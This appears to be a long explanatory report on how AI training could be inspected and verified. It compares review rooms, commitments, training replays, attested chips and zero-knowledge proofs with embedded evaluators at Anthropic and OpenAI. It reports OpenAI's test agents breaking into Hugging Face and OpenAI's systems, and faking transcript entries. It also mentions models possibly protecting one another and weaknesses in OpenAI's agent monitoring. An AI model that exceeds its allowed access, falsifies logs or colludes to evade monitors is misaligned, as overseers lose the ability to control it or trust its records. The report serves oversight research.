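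Inspectors who only count the chips in the earlier example learn little about the company, but they also can't tell how the chips were used, and 10,000 chips could complete 77 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. If they also read the job logs, they can see whether the jobs account for the chips' time, but they learn how often the company runs experiments and still have to trust the job labels. If they read the code as well, they can check the labels but may learn the company's methods.

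Daley argues that this trade-off can become a loop. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more and make governments more afraid of spying. Better AI can speed up the loop. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden run is also better at working out a rival's plans from electricity records, and a government has to consider what future software might find in data it hands over today. Daley draws on work by political scientists, such as Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), on how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. One data centre may serve shoppers, researchers and the army, so inspectors checking one use may see all three.

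He illustrates the politics with the dispute over a nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a ban treated this as proof that nobody could verify one, while supporters stressed how hard muffling would be in practice. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly keep asking whether inspectors would notice a slightly smaller training run.

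Daley doesn't measure any of these effects, so he shows that the loop could happen but not that it will. The six countries with centrifuge technology avoided such a loop in 1983 by agreeing on what inspectors would look for and leaving the machines closed, but they weren't enemies. Daley thinks AI companies and scientists should test what monitoring systems detect and leak before governments harden their positions. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban, and he doubts there is that much time for AI. He also warns that it is too late to find a forbidden training run once someone has copied the finished model, which is a reason to check during training.

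### Who is qualified to inspect?

Inspectors who read code have to understand it well enough to notice a misleading label, but they shouldn't have a stake in the company or its competitors. Few people meet both conditions. Of the 19 experts Thiergart and colleagues thank by name for helping with their draft, eight work or used to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and seven more work for other technology companies. The list suggests that much of the expertise is in industry, though it isn't a fair sample of the field because the drafters sought out people from the industry.

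Inspectors would lose some of their expertise if they had to stay away from AI companies until their ties to the industry faded. Over three years, the computation needed for a given performance would fall by a factor of about 27, and some of the methods they knew would become obsolete. Inspectors who came straight from a developer might know its competitors' weak points and, like the auditors in Gujarat, be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

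An inspectorate might not need to hire many researchers from AI companies. Hiring 100 would take 2 per cent of the roughly 5,000 that Scher and colleagues count at the top companies, though the inspectorate would struggle to match their pay. Governments are short of specialists too. Lohn describes the American cybersecurity agency as understaffed after layoffs.

An inspectorate could recruit engineers and accountants to count chips and read electricity meters, because those skills are common outside AI companies. The shortage of qualified inspectors is worst for code and training methods, where the people best able to spot a violation could also learn the most trade secrets.

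## Can code and training data be examined without being handed over?

Code and training data can be examined without being handed over, within limits. American courts have long let companies' experts read a rival's source code in a guarded room. Such a secure review room, which can also be an isolated computer, lets outsiders read code or data without taking copies away, but it can't stop them from remembering what they saw. Newer technical methods would let inspectors confirm some facts about a training run without reading the code, but most of them aren't ready for use against a government that wants to cheat.

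### How do experts read a rival's code in a lawsuit?

When one company accuses another of using its patented software, its experts need to read the accused program. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains in a guide for judges that in American patent suits the owner makes highly confidential code available for inspection and does not hand it over. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers much of Silicon Valley, publishes a model order with optional rules for source code:

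- The owner puts the code on a secured computer in a secured room with no internet connection, usually at its lawyers' office.
- The other side's experts may not copy code to any device. They can ask for paper copies of limited portions that they need for court papers.
- The owner may watch the experts, but only to prevent copying.
- The owner learns each expert's name, employer and clients over the past five years, and has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches the judge, the owner has to show that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need.
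- Anyone who has seen the code must stay out of patent applications on the same subject until two years after the case ends.

Only the patent rule addresses what experts remember, by restricting the work they can do afterward. An AI inspectorate could similarly bar its inspectors from working on training methods for two years after they leave, by which time much of what they had read would be out of date.

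In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved stricter inspection rules for authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. Its *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) requires the authors' side to give five business days' notice and name everyone who will attend. Visitors must leave their phones outside. They can type notes on a computer in the room but may not copy any code into them, and they can print no more than 50 consecutive pages, perhaps 2,500 lines. The code's owner may watch only from outside the room, presumably so that it can't overhear what the experts are looking for.

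At most three outside experts may see the code, and normally they must never have worked for or advised another company that develops AI for the public. A lawyer who wants to use an expert who has done so must tell the code's owner, who then has ten days to ask the court to block that expert. An AI inspectorate would need the same exception, since much of the expertise is in industry.

These rules can hinder a proper examination. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents* says that lawyers often agree to restrictions without understanding how they affect an expert's method. Under the New York order, for example, experts must supply any analysis software seven days ahead. Experts also can't run training code written for thousands of chips on an isolated computer, so they can read it but can't see what it does.

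The five days' notice does little harm in a lawsuit, because the court can order a company to preserve evidence from the start. A regulator could keep the review room but drop the notice by having each developer keep a review computer ready at all times. The threat of punishment would be harder to copy, because lawyers and experts who break the New York order risk contempt of court, but international inspectors with legal immunity would not.

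### What went wrong with the New York Times's inspection?

According to Futurism, representatives of Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors were the first outsiders to see OpenAI's training data. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) describes the terms. Reviewers came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, showed identification, signed a non-disclosure agreement and a visitors' log, and used a computer with no network connection. They could take notes but could not copy data into them.

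The New York Times and the Daily News, which had sued separately, got a different arrangement. OpenAI gave them two virtual machines, simulated computers running on larger ones, so that their experts could search the training data for their articles. Kowatek's *The New York Times says OpenAI deleted evidence in its copyright lawsuit* reports that the publishers' team spent more than 150 hours searching. According to a letter from the Times's lawyers, described in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, OpenAI's engineers erased the team's programs and search results from one of the machines on 14 November 2024.

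OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names. According to the letter quoted by Wiggers (2024) in *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*, the experts could not tell from the recovered files where OpenAI had used the publishers' articles, and they had to redo their work. The publishers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI's lawyers called it a glitch and told the court that it affected a disk meant for temporary files and followed a change to the machine that the publishers had requested.

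The accident destroyed the inspectors' own work, which they had to keep on a machine that the inspected company controlled, but not the training data. An inspectorate could avoid such a loss by making daily encrypted backups of its results and keeping them under joint seal at the developer's office. The developer would know that no data had left the building, and neither side could lose or alter the results alone.

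In July 2026 the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. They relied on the sworn testimony of an OpenAI employee, most of which remains secret, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). Their lawyers say that OpenAI misled the court for two years about its ability to search its training data and its records of ChatGPT's answers. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026), a spokesman for OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the company was protecting its users' privacy. In an August court filing, OpenAI also denied misrepresenting its search abilities (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI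 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

Whoever is right, the publishers had to rely on OpenAI's description of what its systems could do, and they got an employee's sworn account only after years of litigation. Inspectors could save time by questioning the engineers who maintain the data before negotiating with the company's lawyers.

Courts sometimes require data to leave the owner's premises. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which the judge ordered an AI developer to produce a training dataset and had the two sides write a protocol to protect it from hackers.

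### What did governments learn from reading Huawei's, Microsoft's and Kaspersky's code?

Britain has the longest public record of examining a foreign supplier's code. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei, which made much of the equipment in British phone networks, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff held British security clearances. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw their work and published annual reports.

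The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment, and they found hundreds of flaws. In one product they counted 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, including old versions with known weaknesses. The board's 2019 report attributed the flaws to serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering, and said that British officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

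The staff could not confirm that the code they read was the code in the phone networks. A program called a compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the binary file that a machine runs. If the staff compiled Huawei's source code themselves, they should have got the same file that Huawei had shipped. Huawei's process for building its software was so disorderly that they couldn't show this for its products in general. Inspectors of training code would face the same problem, which the centre ran into despite years of access, cleared staff and a cooperative company.

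In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions, which would force Huawei to use new chips that British officials doubted they could assess. The centre's findings about poor engineering did not settle whether Britain could trust Huawei.

Microsoft has let governments read Windows source code since 2003, and China and Russia both joined in the first year. It later opened centres in several countries, including one in Beijing in 2016. Approved officials can inspect the code at these centres but can't take it away. The participants have published little about what they found. They could hardly have read everything, since Windows has around 50 million lines of code and ten people each reading 1,000 lines a day would need about 20 years. The program is a precedent for a large American company letting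 Chinese officials inspect valuable code under supervision, although Microsoft chose to do so and expected to sell more software as a result.

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first review centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the American government told federal agencies to remove its products. Visitors can read the source code, including that of software updates. They can also compile it and compare the result with the product that customers download, a check that Huawei's evaluators could not complete. The United States still banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, because the Russian government could order the company to misuse its access to customers' computers. Visitors who read the current code can't tell what the next update will contain. AI developers also change their code and models constantly, so one clean inspection would be weak evidence about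 the following month.

### Fingerprints filed before training

A cryptographic commitment would at least stop a developer from swapping files after inspectors ask for them. The developer runs a file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that produce the same string. The developer sends the string to the inspectors and keeps the file. If the inspectors see the file a year later, they run the same formula on it and check whether the result matches the string they were sent.

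The fingerprint of a long file of private code reveals nothing useful about the code. If a file is short enough to guess, an inspector could fingerprint the guesses and look for a match, so the developer adds a secret random number to the file before calculating its fingerprint.

Developers can also commit to a million documents and later reveal only one. They fingerprint each document, then each pair of fingerprints, then each pair of those, until a single fingerprint is left, and file that one. To prove that a document was in the set, they show it along with the 20 other fingerprints needed to recalculate the filed one. Twenty are enough because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

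Commitments are ready to use and take little computing time. A computer that processes a gigabyte a second can fingerprint a terabyte in 17 minutes. But a commitment only shows that a file hasn't changed since the developer fingerprinted it. The developer could have filed the fingerprint of a harmless program and trained its model with a different program.

### Replaying a slice of training

Inspectors can repeat part of the training to check whether the developer used the declared files. Scher and Thiergart list this partial re-running as one way to support compute accounting. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and developers already save copies of the weights along the way. Anyone who starts from one saved copy and uses the same program and data should arrive at the next one.

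Imagine that a developer declares a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which MIRI's draft treaty would monitor but allow. It takes 500 H100 chips about 12 days. The check would work like this:

1. Before training, the developer files fingerprints of the program, the settings, the data in the order the model will see it, and the random number that determines the starting weights.
2. During the run, it saves the weights every 33 minutes, together with the other information it would need to resume training. This divides the run into 500 slices. It sends the inspectors a fingerprint of each save immediately.
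3. After the run, an inspector rolls three ten-sided dice in front of the developer's staff to get a number from 1 to 500, and rolls again if the result is outside that range. The dice show 317.
4. The developer loads the 316th save, the program and the data for slice 317 onto a separate group of 64 chips with no outside connection. The inspector checks that their fingerprints match the ones the developer filed.
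5. The 64 chips repeat the slice, which is 10²¹ FLOP, in about four hours and 20 minutes.
6. A small program that both sides have approved compares the new weights with the 317th save and displays "match" or "no match".
7. The staff erase the chips' memory under the inspector's eye. The inspector leaves with the fingerprints and the result.

The inspector has not read the code or data or seen the weights. The developer can know the date of the visit months ahead, because only the slice chosen by the dice needs to be a surprise. It must not know the result of the roll before it files the fingerprints, because it could then make that slice genuine and fake the rest.

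A match shows that the declared program and data produced the recorded weights in that slice. If the developer had faked 20 of the 500 slices, perhaps to train on banned data, replaying one slice at random would have a 4 per cent chance of finding a fake, and replaying ten would have about a 34 per cent chance. Ten replays would use 2 per cent of the computation of the original run. The developer also has to store the saves. At 800 gigabytes each, they would fill about 400 terabytes and cost about $8,000 a month at $20 a terabyte.

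A mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently, and these differences grow over thousands of steps. The developer can make its chips work in a fixed order, which usually slows them somewhat, or the inspectors can accept small differences, which leaves some room for cheating. After a mismatch, inspectors would normally repeat the slice before accusing anyone.

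Replaying training doesn't show whether the declared code and data are harmless. Someone, or a program that both sides trust, still has to check them against the rule. A determined developer might also design data that looks innocent and passes a replay, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved research problem. A replay covers only declared runs, so inspectors still have to account for chips not used in those runs.

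Rivals would have trouble agreeing on the 64 chips in step 4, because the developer worries that the chips will leak its secrets and the inspector worries that someone has rigged them to report a false match. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that all sides trust, but call that "a tall order". A national regulator checking a company might only need to choose 64 of the company's own chips at random, wipe them and disconnect them.

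### Chips that report what they ran

Some chips can produce signed evidence of what they are running, a feature Nvidia sells as Confidential Computing. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip loads a program, it calculates the program's fingerprint and uses the key to sign a statement, called an attestation, that a genuine chip ran a program with that fingerprint. The inspector checks the signature with a matching public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. The chip also encrypts its work, so even the owner of the building shouldn't be able to read it.

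The inspector never sees the code but has to trust the manufacturer, and trust that nobody has extracted the key. That trust is hard to establish between rival states. China might not trust a key installed by an American company. A chip's owner also has unlimited time to attack it in private. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, among others, described an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted the keys that protected processors use for attestation, then used those keys to bypass Nvidia's protections for AI work. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure chips, which could cost billions of dollars.

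Another option is to put the trusted part outside the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, saves snapshots of its memory and controls which other chips it can exchange data with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that copy the traffic between chips and sensors that measure the chips' electricity use. The United States and China would each have to examine these devices before trusting them, but a simple device would be easier to inspect than an advanced AI chip.

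### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and you would get 20 rounds in a row right only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be almost certain that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

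Software can do something similar for a statement about hidden numbers, such as "none of the 200 job sizes in this fingerprinted log exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP". The developer's computer produces a file that passes a mathematical test only if the statement is true, with a negligible chance of error. Some cryptocurrencies already use proofs of this kind to show that a hidden payment isn't negative. A developer could prove that its log complied with a limit without revealing the size of its experiments, and could hide their number by padding the log with empty entries. The proof would not show that the developer had filled in the log honestly.

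Proving that a whole training run followed the declared program is much harder, because the proof has to cover every calculation. In 2024, a research system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, one step for a model with 10 billion parameters would take more than ten days, and training needs thousands of steps. Faster methods may appear, but inspections of leading developers shouldn't depend on them yet.

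### Tests on the developer's own machines

The simplest way for inspectors to check what a model can do is to run their tests on the developer's own machines, where the weights stay, and take away only the answers. Fingerprints of the weights, taken before and after, can show that nobody changed the file during the tests.

The developer may see the questions, though, and train its next model to pass them. Confidential Computing could hide the tests from the developer and the weights from the inspectors, but only on chips that are secure against their owner. Until such chips exist, inspectors can hold back some of their questions for later visits. Secure chips also wouldn't improve the tests. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so even a securely run test might measure the wrong thing.

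The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What stays hidden | What inspectors must still trust | Cost | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure review room | Nothing that readers can remember | That the developer used the code on display | A room and staff time | Routine in American lawsuits |
| Commitments | The whole file | That the developer fingerprinted the real files | Minutes per terabyte | Ready |
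| Replayed training | Code, data and weights | The replay chips, and that the data wasn't designed to fool them | 2 per cent of the run for ten slices, plus storage | Possible to try at home; unproven between rivals |
| Attested hardware | Code, data and weights | The manufacturer, and that nobody has extracted a key | Low on chips that have the feature; very high if chips need replacing | On sale, but a capable owner can probably defeat it |
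| Zero-knowledge proofs | Everything except the answer | That the log or data is genuine | Low for simple sums; prohibitive for large training runs | Ready only for simple statements |
| Tests on the developer's machines | Weights and code | That the machine runs the declared model | Days or weeks of staff time | In use |

### Are these methods too immature to rely on?

Opponents of inspections argue that nobody can verify an AI agreement confidentially until these tools work, and the people developing the tools largely agree. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install special hardware in data centres and build one data centre that all parties have checked. Baker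 and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and expect states to be able to evade the three chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, are closer to ready, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

For the Oxford estimate, Harack and colleagues assume a difficult case in which small data centres can train a large model together almost as efficiently as one big site, better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed, and militaries and spies use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. An agreement could start sooner if it exempted military sites or came into force while training still needed huge clusters.

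Scher and Thiergart reply that inspectors with physical access can often do without technology that doesn't exist yet. Chips that securely report their own location would be convenient, but inspectors can already count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody moves them. Slowing the connections between groups of chips, checking electricity records and interviewing staff don't require new technology either. Governments could start doing all of this immediately if they agreed to it.

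Using human inspectors in place of immature technical tools is a good reply to the claim that nobody could verify a limit on large training runs today. But it does little to reassure a developer worried about secrecy, because those tools are the ones that would hide the most from inspectors, and people doing the same work would have to see more.

All these methods fit into the three approaches that Shih and colleagues distinguish. Review rooms and visits fit best under oversight, commitments and mathematical proofs under proof, and attested chips and monitoring devices under infrastructure. Their paper for the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, also examines how governments can turn their goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, inspectors could use any of the three approaches to check that "no job on these chips exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP",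 whereas "this model is safe" is too vague to check.

Governments could start with human inspectors and replace them as the tools improve. An inspector might read job logs in 2027, then be replaced by a program that reports only violations, and later by a proof of compliance. Some of the later checks need records from before they start, so regulators would gain by collecting fingerprints of training data now, even if nobody ever asks to see the files. A developer can't expect a rival to trust a fingerprint first produced in 2030 for data it used in 2027. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A country that builds its commercial data centres far from its military ones can let inspectors visit the commercial sites without showing them the military ones.

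## Do outside evaluators working inside companies make surprise visits unnecessary?

An embedded evaluator who can open any file on any day doesn't need to arrive unannounced, because the company can't predict what the evaluator will read next. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 give evaluators only part of that freedom. Evaluators can stay long enough to find things that a one-day visit would miss, but the companies chose them, keep some information from them and can redact some of what they publish. These arrangements could make surprise visits largely unnecessary at a company that wants outsiders to find its mistakes, but they are a poor substitute when a company or government is hiding something.

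### What happened with resident bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to American bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Government examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. They read internal reports, question staff and can demand almost any record, and the bank can't send them away.

Closer supervision seems to make banks safer. In a 2020 paper, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared banks of similar size that received different amounts of examiners' time. The banks with more supervision made less risky loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or earning less. The economists worked for one of the supervisors, though, and their result can't show whether examiners need to be based at the bank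 to be useful.

Resident examiners have also missed or tolerated serious misconduct. Staff at Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers may not have asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose examiners worked inside the bank, knew in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices but did not fine it until 2016. The lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington took a job there in 2002. Senate investigators later reported that Riggs had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide millions of dollars, and that the examiner seemed to have become an advocate for the bank. In 2004 Congress made senior examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they had recently examined.

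The examiners at Wells Fargo had good reason and legal authority to look harder. Working inside the bank gave them information but didn't make them act on it. An AI inspectorate could copy the one-year ban and move its evaluators between companies every few years, although each new evaluator would need months to learn a developer's systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine what its agents had done, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access.

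OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also left out a later break-in by the agents into OpenAI's own systems, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

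The investigators saw more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had made unavailable to its own researchers too.

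The evaluators could draw much firmer conclusions because OpenAI invited them back. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, which OpenAI found with a simpler search for agents that used the main message board. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to these transcripts and concluded that they now had the vast majority of the relevant activity. An inspector who left after a two-day visit would have had only the first 285 or so.

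They also found that at least 96 transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked. All the examples they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler examples. An inspector reading logs therefore has to consider that an AI system may have altered them without its developer's knowledge. That risk remains even if the developer is honest and the visit is unannounced.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some figures. The investigators paraphrased other passages and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings but admitted that some of their decisions reflected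 a worry that developers might not invite outsiders after future incidents. A public inspector with a legal right to enter would not have that worry.

### METR at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting them publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI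 said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

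Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
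- In the top tier, which so far contains only METR, they have access close to an employee's and similar rights to publish.

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding architecture would leave a serious gap in an inspection. METR presumably can't read the code that defines a model or examine the weights file directly, because both reveal the architecture. It could still test how the model behaves and read internal risk reviews, but it would struggle to check compliance with a rule like the one in MIRI's draft treaty that limits training to approved techniques.

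METR published reviews of two chapters of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, according to its list of updates. The reviews came too soon after the agreement to show how much working inside Anthropic adds.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, the assessors may use some of the materials the company's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on the evaluation. On paper, OpenAI's offer covers code more clearly than Anthropic's, but each assessor has a narrower task.

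| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored practice tasks; a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is planned |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after post-training |
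| Goodfire | Study models' internal calculations during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will have six people on the project for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the project's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

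OpenAI can also limit what Apollo sees for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, according to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* on the Russian technology site The Geek. METR has more freedom. It can set its own priorities and choose which experiments to run, but only on the one training run that the agreement covers.

METR will hold confidential information from both companies, which makes it a more attractive target for hackers. It disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

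### The White House accord

OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures but, The Indian Express reports, has no rules on how evaluations should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which gives an evaluator nothing to enforce. A company could claim to comply by hiring a friendly firm for a week.

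An Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits starting in 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### How do the terms compare with an inspection?

| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Unscheduled inspection by a public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
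| Who chooses the target? | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | Largely METR, outside the off-limits material | OpenAI and the assessor agree the scope | The authority |
| Who can end access? | OpenAI, which issued each invitation | Presumably Anthropic, since the arrangement is voluntary | Presumably OpenAI, for the same reason | The authority; a company that refuses breaks the law |
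| Who pays? | METR, with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI | METR takes no fee; Anthropic provides laptops and offices | METR takes no fee; OpenAI provides computing power for Apollo | Taxpayers |
| Who may publish? | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | METR, after narrow redactions | Apollo, after redactions and with limits on using staff conversations | The authority, which must protect trade secrets |
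| Are code, weights and data covered? | Messages and transcripts only | Most internal risk information, but not model architecture or customer data | Some of each, as the task requires | Whatever the law or treaty allows |

Surprise depends mostly on whether the company knows in advance what an evaluator will examine. An evaluator with a login to Anthropic's systems can decide in the morning to read a file that afternoon. An evaluator who has to ask an employee for the file reveals what they are looking for before they get it, even after four months in the building. The Hugging Face investigators relied on such requests, and Apollo may have to whenever it needs something outside its agreed access.

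### Can six people cover a large laboratory?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doesn't think so. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that the comparison with banks works against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of procedure. He expects evaluators with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee receives.

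The Hugging Face investigation supports him. METR reports that most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Even if each were only a million tokens long, one person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 36 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents that they considered often unreliable. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had used the message board, so it would be a bad choice of assistant if the models had been protecting one another.

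Evaluators can check a random sample of training jobs instead of reading everything. If the list of jobs is complete, the sample has a good chance of revealing a repeated violation. Krell calls partial coverage "sampling error dressed up as assurance", which is fair when auditors look only at what they have time to reach, but a random sample has a known margin of error. A small team can also find serious faults. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and in October METR reported that they had found several new weaknesses. Showing that no others remained would take many more people.

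### Do the evaluators depend on the companies?

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model. Faculty is not a third party in the usual sense, because its owner is one of Anthropic's business partners. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but the managers who run the partnership would want to keep that business.

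Goodfire has a different tie to OpenAI, the company it is assessing. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, because OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and computing credits. It used roughly $400,000 of credits on the Hugging Face case, a small sum compared with the roughly $71 million in funding commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026. But METR can't work without access, which only the companies can grant. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that this access "comes at a cost".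 The investigators' account of their drafting decisions is evidence for her view.

The factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. METR is not paid for its work at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies still choose their evaluators. A regulator could assign evaluators from a list of qualified ones, although that would need a law. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter that sets out minimum conditions for evaluators, including independent control over findings and protection from retaliation. METR separately asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about limits on access.

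### Has OpenAI given the access that Altman promised?

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

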